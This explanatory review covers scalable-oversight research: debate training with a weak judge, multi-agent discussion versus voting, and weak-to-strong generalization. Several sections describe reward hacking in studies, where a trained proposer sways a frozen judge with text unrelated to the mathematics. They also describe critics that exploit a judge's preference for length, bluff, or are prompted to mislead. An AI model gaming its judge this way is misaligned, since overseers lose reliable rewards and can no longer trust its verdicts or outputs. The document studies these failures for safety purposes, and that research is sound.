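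For the smaller pairing, debate had no advantage over a single consultant in the main comparison, where Elasky and colleagues measured 0.739 with debate and 0.741 with one consultant. The control therefore shows only that a second consultant can make a weak judge worse, and even that depends on the measure. Plain accuracy fell by 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.087). Debate's 0.739 isn't directly comparable with the two consultants' 0.638, because the single consultant scored 0.741 in the main comparison and 0.694 in the control.

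Another weakness of the control is that the second consultant does a different job from the critic. The critic uses its tokens to check the first solution, while the second consultant writes and defends another one, which gives the judge more to assess and no new information about the first. The result is evidence that adding a speaker isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether the gain comes from debate in particular or from any checking of the same solution. To test that, a control could give the judge the critic's token budget for its own reasoning, or let it vote several times on the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues call their control preliminary and leave the ARC-AGI-2 version for later.

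### Majority voting

This problem has already come up in research on a different kind of debate, called multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. There is no weaker judge and there are no assigned sides. The method aims to improve the model's answers, and the final answer is usually the most common one. An obvious control is to skip the discussion and take a majority vote over independent answers, a method known as self-consistency.

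*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with GPT-3.5 on grade-school mathematics problems. Three copies of the model each gave an initial answer and then discussed the problem for two rounds, for a total of nine responses.

| Responses | Majority vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

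A single response was right 76.7% of the time. Earlier work had compared the discussion with a vote among three responses, one for each copy of the model, and the discussion did slightly better than that vote. When the discussion and the vote each used nine responses, the discussion did five percentage points worse.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested five copies of a model on seven benchmarks, comparing several discussion formats with a vote over the five initial answers. The discussions therefore used more computation than the vote. The table gives average accuracy, using the best discussion format for each model.

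| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote over five answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.5% |

Most of voting's average lead over discussion with Qwen comes from one set of simple arithmetic problems, on which voting scored 99% and discussion 76%. Without that benchmark, two rounds of discussion would be about level with the vote.

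Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a model's belief works like five marbles in a bag, three for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It hears an answer from an identical copy and adds a marble for that answer. With probability 0.6 the copy is right, and the belief rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 the copy is wrong, and the belief falls to 3/6. The expected belief afterwards is:

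0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

On average, the discussion changes nothing, no matter how many rounds it lasts. A process with this property is called a martingale. The vote does better because it combines several independent draws, so the most likely answer tends to win.

The proof assumes that the models count each other's answers and ignore the reasons for them, whereas debate's proponents expect those reasons to favour the truth. Choi and colleagues found that discussion improved when they gave correct responses more influence. The theorem therefore shows what happens if arguments don't influence the models, and experiments have to establish whether they do.

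In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) later controlled hidden reasoning too, giving single models and groups the same total number of thinking tokens for questions that require combining several facts. According to a summary in *PACE* (2026), debate led by 7.7 points with 100 thinking tokens, but a budget that small cut the reasoning short in both conditions. The single model led by about one point at 500 tokens and by 2 to 3.5 points from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

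These results don't carry over directly to debates before a weaker judge. The participants in a discussion are equally capable, so a vote among them can replace the discussion, but a vote among weak judges can't supply knowledge that none of them has. The Arcadia follow-up comment reports an advantage of about 20 points for averaging over critiques, and contrasts this with the finding that simple voting matches more elaborate methods. A critique from a stronger model may therefore add something that a vote doesn't.

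Voting also can't replace oversight of the stronger model. Copies of a model that share a misconception will outvote the occasional correct answer, and copies that all have a reason to deceive may agree on the same lie. But voting is an easy control to add to debate experiments. The judge could vote several times on the solution alone, using the same total compute as a debate. Any advantage debate still had would have to come from something other than repeated sampling of the judge.

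## Do the gains hold when debaters are trained?

The experiments described so far mostly test whether debate helps a judge assess the work of a fixed model. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and the main outcome is then proposer accuracy, meaning whether the trained model's own solutions are correct. In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues would deploy the proposer's first answer and discard everything the critic wrote.

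The judge's reliability still matters, but it can change during training because a proposer may learn to make wrong solutions look right. This is reward hacking, where a model gets higher rewards by exploiting mistakes in the reward instead of doing the task better.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports an experiment without an opponent, in which a small model was trained on grade-school mathematics with its own verdicts as the reward. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Its acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%. Changing the judge might not have helped much. Of the 255 answers newly accepted by judges from all three model families after one round of training, 117 had previously been accepted by none of them.

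Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters can make a judge more accurate. But they assigned the answers the debaters argued for, so their experiment couldn't show whether a model's own answers would improve.

### A trained proposer and a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that they kept frozen, meaning that it learned nothing during training. The stronger model started slightly below the judge's own 66.7% on these problems and soon overtook it. They compared three kinds of training:

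- **Judge only.** The proposer writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- **Debate.** A critic replies to the solution before the judge decides. The critic is the same model with a different prompt, and both roles train together.
- **True answers.** A program compares the final answer with the answer key. This is the upper reference.

The judge votes eight times on each solution. If six votes accept it, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25, before any penalties for format or length. Both players can reason privately before they write.

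To track the judge's reliability, the researchers use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP correct solutions and FP wrong ones, and rejects FN correct solutions and TN wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. The invented figures below show what reward hacking looks like on this measure.

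| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted (of 75) | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong solutions accepted (of 25) | 10 | 22 |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Proposer's accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Judge's MCC | 0.58 | 0.24 |

MCC can fall without reward hacking, because as a proposer improves, its remaining errors tend to be on harder problems, where honest mistakes are also harder to spot. But the judge-only runs showed clear evidence of reward hacking, as the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The proposer learned to sway the judge with text unrelated to the mathematics, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

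On one of the problems, the judge missed an error in the proposer's reasoning. A boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters? The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But letter 9 might already have been typed, or might arrive later in the afternoon, so the correct answer is 704. The judge repeated the proposer's reasoning and accepted 128.

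In one debate, the proposer calculated a minimum from a condition that was necessary but not sufficient. The critic pointed out in a few sentences that no real numbers reach that minimum, and the judge checked this and rejected the solution.

### How large is the gain in peak accuracy?

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
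| Debate | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

Debate gains 2.11 of the 4.67 points between judge-only training and training on true answers, which gives the PGR of 45% reported earlier. This figure is imprecise because the upper reference, training on true answers, comes from a single run. If its true peak were 75.85%, the lower end of its interval, the PGR would be 66%.

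Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this is overconfident. Their calculation treats the model's repeated attempts at each question as independent. If the data were equivalent to only a quarter as many independent attempts, the same two-point difference would give a probability of about 93%.

The way the peaks were measured may also favour debate slightly. Each run's reported accuracy comes from the stretch of training with the best validation results. Chance inflates a maximum picked this way, and tends to inflate it more on a long plateau than on a brief peak because there are more stretches to choose from. Choosing the stretch on one half of the validation questions and measuring accuracy on the other half would avoid this.

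The researchers consider the plateau more important than the two points. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

### Could a slower learning rate explain the plateau?

The debate runs differed from the judge-only runs in more than the presence of a critic:

| What differed in the debate runs | Probable effect |
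|---|---|
| The learning rate was four times lower | Delays reward hacking, but also slows learning of the task |
| About half of each batch trained the critic | Leaves less training for the proposer, but may teach the shared model to find errors |
| Accuracy took more steps to peak | Makes debate more expensive |
| The critic reasoned privately about each solution | Gives the judge the benefit of extra computation by a stronger model |
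| Critiques had a word limit | Keeps the critic from overwhelming the judge, but may cut useful objections |

The learning rate is the most serious problem for the comparison. It sets how far each update moves the model, and the researchers lowered it for debate to keep training with two players stable. If the distance a model moves is roughly proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps, the proposer in a full debate run moved only as far as a judge-only proposer does in the first quarter of an equally long run, or less if half the batch went to the critic. In the judge-only runs, the most common form of reward hacking appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training. A judge-only run at debate's learning rate might therefore have looked fairly healthy at the end too.

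Neither the main paper nor its appendices report such a run. The slower rate could explain some of the higher peak, because smaller updates are less noisy and may let a model learn more mathematics before it starts exploiting the judge. But the slower rate and the shared batch may also have limited how much the proposer learned. If so, the two-point difference would understate what debate can do.

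Some results suggest that the critic matters. To see when the players stopped improving, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of steps and the proposer for about the first 40%, when accuracy also levelled off. If the critic only slowed down what happens in a judge-only run, accuracy should peak and then start to decline, not stay level for the remaining 60% of steps, although a slow enough decline could look like a plateau.

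The 2026 version of the pixel experiment has no learning rate, because a program searches for the agents' best moves instead of training them. The experimenters varied how hard the program searched against a frozen judge. With a stronger search, consultants chose the correct image class less often on all six image sets, by 3.1% to 22.8%, while debate stayed about level. An opponent can therefore prevent the decline even when nothing slows the agents' learning. However, debate at its best setting beat a consultant that didn't optimize its choice of pixels by at most 2.9%. Optimizing less was nearly as good as adding an opponent in that experiment, which is the worry about the lower learning rate.

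The obvious control would be a judge-only run at the lower rate, with enough extra steps for the proposer to move as far as it did in the original runs. It would also help to plot the judge's MCC against the model's distance from its starting point instead of the number of steps.

### Limits on the critic's words

The successful debate runs used the prompt and a length penalty to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer answers. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. They think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

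A debate's token budget is therefore part of the protocol. More words could let the critic explain a subtle error better, but they also give it more room to influence the judge in other ways. With 150 words, the critic was already more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The limit applies only to the text the judge sees, so the critic could still reason privately at any length.

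Because the critiques are short, debate probably didn't win just by giving the judge more to read. But the critic's private reasoning, which has no equivalent in the judge-only runs, could still have given debate an advantage. Giving the judge the same amount of extra computation would test this.

The limits may also make the comparison unfair, since the researchers adjusted the debate after seeing it fail. They also tried to improve the judge-only method, for instance by having the proposer write numbered steps with a character limit on each, but accuracy peaked lower with this format and then fell faster. They didn't report a judge-only run with a cap on the length of the whole solution.

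Prompting the critic to be honest did not remove the need for a word limit. A critic prompted to confirm correct solutions often did so early in training. By the end, it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic prompted to attack, because it received a reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

### What the failed variants show

The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions from separate attempts and rewarding the one it preferred. This resembles double consultancy, which had been a strong baseline in experiments without further training. Here the proposer hacked the judge faster than in judge-only training with about the same number of judgments. A likely reason is that both solutions are often correct. If a model is right 73% of the time, two attempts at the same problem will both be right more than half the time. The judge then has to choose on something other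 than correctness, and training rewards the proposer for it.

Other preliminary runs, in which the critic didn't learn or the rules allowed draws, did no better than judge-only training. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's results, where ordinary critiques worked about as well as the strongest ones. But training may find tricks that work on many questions, which best-of-N can't reveal. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their training data, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific.

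The fixed-critic result is still weak evidence because the paper gives no figures for it and doesn't state the learning rate. A full run with a fixed critic at the lower learning rate used for debate would be especially useful, since it would keep the critic and the slow learning but remove the critic's ability to adapt.

The researchers also used true answers to train a critic, this time keeping the proposer fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. It can evidently recognize many errors that it can't convince the judge of, perhaps because the judge's verdicts are noisy or hard to change. A stronger critic may therefore add little if the judge stays the same.

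### An extra rebuttal for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. They compared judge-only training, debate, and debate with a rebuttal from the proposer.

The judge's MCC held up best with the rebuttal and worst with judge-only training, and the proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the normal judge. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal had not helped the normal judge, apparently because its performance was already stable.

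The gain from the rebuttal is better evidence for debate than the main comparison in one respect. The paper describes the lower learning rate as a setting for training with several players, so both kinds of debate presumably used it. If they did, the learning rate can't explain why the rebuttal helped.

The result also limits the conclusions we can draw from experiments without training. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals hardly changed a judge's verdicts on finished solutions, but their critics had no incentive to mislead. A critic trained to win learns to attack correct solutions too, and a rebuttal lets the proposer defend them.

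The rebuttal also gives the stronger model another turn, so it doesn't isolate the effect of answering the critic. A control could let the proposer add the same number of words without seeing the critique. The critic often bluffed, and the proposer became more forceful in reply instead of more careful. Even so, the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal.

In a further test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction with or without a critic, because solving the problem earned the reward more easily. When they also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the judge became less reliable, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate. They call this a mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

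### When accuracy rises while the judge gets worse

Another group's 2026 training experiment shows more clearly that a proposer can improve while its judge becomes less reliable. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, as both proposer and critic on the harder questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. The judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or the same Qwen model. The experiment compared judge-only training, training on true answers, and two kinds of debate, one that stopped after the critique and one that added a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic.

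With the Llama judge, the proposer's accuracy in both debates fell between the judge-only result and the result with true answers, as the researchers had hoped. With the Qwen judge, the methods were hard to tell apart because that judge was nearly perfect from the start.

But the critic also learned to argue against almost every solution. In the longer debate, the Llama judge's agreement with the true answers fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened more gradually with the Qwen judge. The researchers attribute this to the debate's rules, which rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution and always gave the critic the last word.

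Accuracy could keep rising because the training compared each solution with other attempts at the same question. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so only the differences matter. Suppose a group has four correct and four wrong solutions:

| | Reward, mild critic | Reward, harsh critic |
|---|---|---|
| Each correct solution | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Each wrong solution | 0.72 | 0.02 |
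| Group average | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Signal for correct solutions | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Signal for wrong solutions | −0.04 | −0.04 |

The harsh critic lowers every reward by 0.70, but training still pushes the proposer towards correct solutions just as strongly. This holds only while the judge prefers correct solutions on average. If the critic gets every solution rejected with certainty, correct and incorrect solutions earn the same reward and the proposer has nothing to learn from. The training signal can therefore remain useful when a critic uses tricks, but a developer can't assume that it will last.

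Kenton and colleagues criticize the experiment because the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH questions and judge the solutions. They think this led the researchers to weaken the model artificially by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. If so, some of the gain may have come from learning to fit solutions within the limit. All the training methods had the same limit, so the limit doesn't obviously favour debate over judge-only training, but it makes it harder to know what the model learned.

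The other group doesn't appear to have published a reply, but its report had already acknowledged the underlying difficulty that datasets with reliable answers and room for improvement are hard to find, because developers have trained on many of them. The researchers also reported only one run per condition, had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the judge-only ones, and hadn't tested a fixed critic. They made no claim about which method is better.

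Critics exploited the judge in both experiments when they were allowed to write enough, so the two disagree less than their main results suggest. The critic in the Qwen experiment could write up to 768 tokens per turn, or very roughly 550 words, which is several times the limit in the successful Gemini runs. Running both setups with the same word limit would show how much of the difference comes from the critic's budget rather than the models, the problems or the length of training.

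### Prover-estimator debate

Another approach is to change the rules of debate so that exploiting the other side doesn't help a debater win. In ordinary debate, a dishonest debater can split an argument into many steps and hide the flaw in one that is very hard to check. In prover-estimator debate, a prover model splits a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator model gives each a probability of being true. The prover then chooses which smaller claim to debate next, ideally one where the estimator is most mistaken.

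*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a trained prover will answer correctly with probability at least 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error term. The argument must not depend on a small part of the evidence, and the prover must make only claims whose answers it knows. If the prover can't find arguments that meet these conditions, its expected reward falls below a known threshold, so a developer could tell from the reward whether training had worked. That would be a large improvement on judge-only training, where reward can rise while accuracy falls. But the guarantee assumes that training reaches an equilibrium of the game.

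In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a debate system with a prover and an estimator on QuALITY questions. Their main models had only one billion parameters. Much more capable models checked the final claims, so this wasn't a test of weak oversight. Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator trained in every iteration, but the prover trained only in every fifth, so it received at most 20 updates.

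They also ran the debates without updating either model, to measure how much the results fluctuated by chance. With training, the estimator's errors varied slightly less at first but showed no steady improvement, and its accuracy hovered around 60%. The prover hardly changed during training, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters also showed no clear learning.

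Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just due to scale. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the prover barely changed, so its behavior doesn't show where the game's incentives would lead. They themselves list small models, shallow debates and incoherent smaller claims among the likely causes. They suggest training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable before training the two models against each other.

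## How much of weak-to-strong generalization is knowledge the strong model already had?

In weak-to-strong training, a small model labels some examples and a larger model trains on the labels. The larger model usually ends up more accurate than its teacher. There are no debaters or critics who could learn to mislead a judge, and the main confound is what the larger model knew before it saw any labels. If it could already do the task, its lead over the teacher mostly reflects that knowledge and shows little about how well the supervision worked.

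### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had been trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The student is the larger model trained on the weak labels, and a copy trained on true labels serves as the ceiling.

The researchers tested three kinds of task: yes/no questions made from 22 public language datasets; chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move; and reward modelling, where it had to predict which of several chatbot replies a person preferred. The table gives the share of the performance gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student recovered (PGR).

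| Tasks | PGR with plain training | PGR with the most successful changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with a confidence loss |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models are close in size | Higher when models of intermediate size pass the labels along |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | 30–40% with extra training on the task's text and early stopping on true labels |

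Plain training pulls the student's answers towards the weak labels. The confidence loss also pulls them towards the answers to which the student already gives the most probability, even where the labels disagree. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the two models were close in size, it helped little or made things slightly worse. The biggest improvement in the study therefore came from giving the labels less weight and the student's own predictions more, which suggests that the student already had much of the needed knowledge.

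### When is prior knowledge a problem?

Weak-to-strong generalization is meant to use what the strong model already knows. Burns and colleagues want the weak supervisor to show a superhuman model which of its existing skills to apply. Researchers call this eliciting knowledge. They don't expect the supervisor to teach the model new skills.

Prior knowledge becomes a confound when the model got it in a way that won't be available later. The GPT-4 models were pretrained on a huge amount of human writing, which probably included questions much like the test questions. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage, and they think it highly likely that the pretraining data contained, in some form, questions similar to those in SciQ, a dataset of simple science questions. For a task that no human can do, there may be no human text with the right answers. A model might still acquire the skill,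 for example through reinforcement learning, but the skill could be harder to elicit, so today's results may be too optimistic.

Burns and colleagues also worry that future students will be better at copying their supervisors' mistakes. In their experiments, larger students copied fewer of the mistakes they were trained on than smaller students did. But pretraining on human writing gives a model a great deal of practice at predicting people, and the students had no particular practice at predicting the small language models that supervised them. In tests with artificial labels, students did worse when the supervisor's errors were easier to imitate.

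### What PGR leaves out

Suppose a weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, its student 80% and the ceiling model 90%. The PGR is (80 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 67%, which looks like a success for weak supervision. If the strong model scores 78% with a plain instruction before training on the weak labels, those labels added two points. Measured from 78%, the student recovered 2 of the 12 points up to the ceiling, or 17%.

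A student that ignored the labels completely and stayed at 78% would still get a PGR of 60%. If its supervisor had scored 70% instead of 60%, the same student would get 40%. A high PGR can therefore come from a poor supervisor and a student that needed no help. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the best models reach a PGR of 100% on mathematics problems. These students matched models trained on true labels, but PGR doesn't measure how close they were before training.

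*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports the missing figure for a real experiment, which used 15 of the same language tasks and 12 pairs of open models. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the students had 7 to 9 billion.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training on weak labels | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Strong model after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
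| Strong model after training on true labels | 86.3% |

On these averages the PGR is 46%. The strong model started out four points worse than its supervisor, and training on the weak labels added 7.4 points. So strong models don't always need the labels as little as the one in the invented example did. But a model's score before training may be a poor measure of what it knows.

### Prompting the strong model

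The simplest control is to ask the strong model to do the task without any weak labels. Burns and colleagues tried this on seven of their language tasks. They prompted the model with an instruction alone (zero-shot) or an instruction plus five correctly labelled examples (five-shot), and compared both with full training on true labels.

Most model sizes did poorly with either prompt, but accuracy rose sharply for the largest. With five examples, the largest models were competitive with fully trained ones on many tasks. The researchers conclude that it is fairly easy to elicit what these large models know about many of the tasks. They also suspect that leakage helps prompting more than training, because a prompt works best when the model has seen similar text before.

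They then replaced the five true labels with weak ones, and accuracy fell, so label quality mattered. But for the largest students, five weak labels in a prompt worked at least as well as plain training on the whole weakly labelled set. Training with the confidence loss still generally did better than both. A study that reports a gain from weak-to-strong training should therefore at least show that the student beats the same model with a good prompt.

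### Eliciting knowledge without a supervisor

A prompt can miss a lot of what a model knows. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models produce their own training labels, with no supervisor at all. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels that fit together:

1. It starts with a few examples, typically eight, and labels them at random.
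2. It picks another example and gives it the label the model considers most likely in view of the labels so far.
3. It repairs contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both being marked correct.
4. It keeps the new label if the overall score improves, and occasionally even if it doesn't, so that the search can escape from a bad start. It also revisits earlier labels.

The score for a set of labels is:

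U = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The constant α sets the relative weight of the two parts. For example, a model might have to label the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Given that the first is true, the model can predict that the second is too, because both follow from the same idea of harmlessness. Labels that mix several ideas are harder to predict from each other, so they score lower.

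Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the resulting labels. The tasks were to check solutions to grade-school math problems, recognize common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), pick the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and guess which of two blog posts a man had written.

| Task | Zero-shot prompt | Trained on the model's own labels | Trained on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
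| Mathematics | about 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% (true) |
| TruthfulQA | about 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% (true) |
| Alpaca | about 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |
| Author's gender | not given | 79.7% | 80.5% (true) |

On TruthfulQA, training on true labels scored 32 points higher than the zero-shot prompt, but the model's own labels produced all but about one point of that gain. A zero-shot prompt is therefore a weak control, and the 78% in the invented example might also understate what that model knew. The strength of the control also depends on the elicitation method. An earlier unsupervised method, which relies on logical consistency alone, reached only 63% on TruthfulQA.

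One alternative explanation is that these models tolerate noisy labels so well that any roughly accurate set would do. To test this, Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some of the true labels until the set was exactly as accurate as the model's own. Models learned substantially less from the flipped set. The researchers suspect that the model's own labels work better because they match its understanding of the task, even where they're wrong. If so, the accuracy of a weak supervisor's labels doesn't determine how useful they are.

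On the gender task, weak supervision failed where elicitation succeeded. People were right on only 60% of the test pairs, and their training labels were 53.8% accurate. Models prompted with those labels scored well below the 80% they reached with their own labels.

Unsupervised elicitation fails when a task depends on a rule the model hasn't learned. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, and asked a model to judge which of two poems was better. The model's own labels did no better than guessing, since nothing it had learned about good poems involved the sun. Such a rule has to come from outside the model, so this kind of task would be a good test of whether weak labels can teach a strong model something new as well as elicit existing knowledge.

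Outside labels also helped on some realistic tasks. Wen and colleagues used 5,000 pairs of replies to train reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Training on high-quality human labels gave better results on average than training on the model's own labels. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on human labels scored 66%.

These results don't rule out leakage. Wen and colleagues couldn't inspect Llama's pretraining data, and they offer the low zero-shot scores as one reason to worry less about contamination. But the same models scored up to 90.9% after training on their own labels, so a low zero-shot score doesn't mean that a model has learned nothing relevant. The data for the Claude assistant is stronger evidence because it wasn't in the pretraining data. This rules out memorized examples but not broader leakage, since Claude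 had surely read plenty of human text about what makes a reply helpful.

### Training on the task's text, and knowing when to stop

Weak-to-strong training gives the student both labels and a large set of examples from the task, and the examples might help by themselves. Burns and colleagues tested this on reward modelling. They first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing it which replies people had preferred, and then trained it on weak labels.

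The extra step raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The ceiling model got the same step, so the gain doesn't come from a mismatch between the student and its reference. Some of what a student gains from task data therefore requires no supervisor. Burns and colleagues warn of some leakage here too, because people or stronger models may have written the replies. Using replies only from weaker models would avoid this.

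Using true labels to decide when to stop training also, in effect, adds them to the supervision. When the student is much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rises at first and then falls as it begins to copy the supervisor's errors. Finding the peak requires true labels, which a real overseer doesn't have. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was best, which requires no true labels. Burns and colleagues call stopping at the true peak cheating and don't count it as a valid technique.

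Repeated testing can have a milder version of the same effect. The researchers checked their methods against true labels many times during development. To limit this effect, they left GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of these checks.

### Students that never saw any labels

The most direct way to exclude leakage is to use a student whose pretraining contained no human descriptions of the task. Burns and colleagues did this with images. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise two DINO models, which had been pretrained on pictures without labels or captions.

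AlexNet labelled 40,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged and trained only a linear probe, a simple classifier that works from a model's internal representation of each picture. They tested the probe on 10,000 other pictures.

| | DINO ResNet-50 | DINO ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (supervisor) | 56.6% | 56.6% |
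| Student trained on AlexNet's labels | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Ceiling trained on true labels | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| PGR | 57.8% | 41.5% |

Both students beat their supervisor, although neither was pretrained with labels. A likely explanation is that DINO already represents similar objects in similar ways. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so there were about 40 pictures of each. If AlexNet labels 23 of the 40 pictures of one dog breed correctly and scatters its mistakes over other categories, a probe will learn the majority label for all 40 because their representations are similar.

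The labels also connected DINO's categories to names, which the model didn't have. A prompt couldn't have done this, because DINO can't follow instructions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that weak labels can draw on knowledge that didn't come from human text.

It is still a small test, with one supervisor and one dataset, and Burns and colleagues call it a proof of concept. DINO was trained without labels, but on many photographs of ordinary objects, which people can classify easily. The safety of a long program may not be visible in a model's representations in the same way. The two columns also show that PGR can mislead when used to compare students. The ViT model gained 7.6 points over AlexNet and the ResNet model only 4.1, yet the ResNet model has the higher PGR because its ceiling is lower.

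Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, varied the amount of pretraining instead. They took 154 versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining, and trained each on labels from a 1-billion-parameter model of the same family. The tasks were to predict which replies people find more helpful or harmless.

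Students from the earliest versions, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat their supervisor. Later versions succeeded, and their accuracy then levelled off. The result depended closely on how well a linear probe could read the relevant concept from the model before weak-to-strong training. For Pythia on harmlessness, the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation. Some of this relationship is expected, because the students were also simple classifiers on top of an unchanged model.

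This shows that pretraining matters, but not which part of it matters. A later version was trained on more text of every kind, so it has better general skills as well as more exposure to human opinions about helpful replies. Researchers could separate the two by removing only the text about one task from the pretraining data and repeating the experiment.

### Can a weak supervisor add knowledge?

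A weak supervisor trained on a task may also know things that its strong student doesn't. To test this, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* sorts questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model each got them right.

When the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. It can't have learned these answers by copying the supervisor, so they suggest that training elicited knowledge the student already had. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* attributes these answers to knowledge the student learned from the supervisor.

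Chance could explain some of the 42.2%. These are yes/no questions, so a second ceiling model trained with a different random seed would also correctly answer some of the questions the first one got wrong. The researchers could have measured this by training that second model and comparing the two.

The same concern applies to the study's new estimate of the ceiling. It counts a question as solvable if either the supervisor or the ceiling model gets it right, which raises the ceiling from 86.3% to 89.2%. This method also counts lucky guesses. If two people answer yes/no questions by tossing coins, at least one will be right 75% of the time. The true figure is probably lower than 89.2%, though the study gives reason to doubt that training on true labels is a strict upper limit.

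The study also found that students gained more when they and their supervisors made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in the two models' accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 language models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, students may gain less from their supervisors in future.

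### What the 2026 theory proves

Several theory papers from 2026 study when weak labels can elicit what a model learned in pretraining. They prove results about simplified models in which pretraining provides a useful starting point and the rest of the training uses weak labels.

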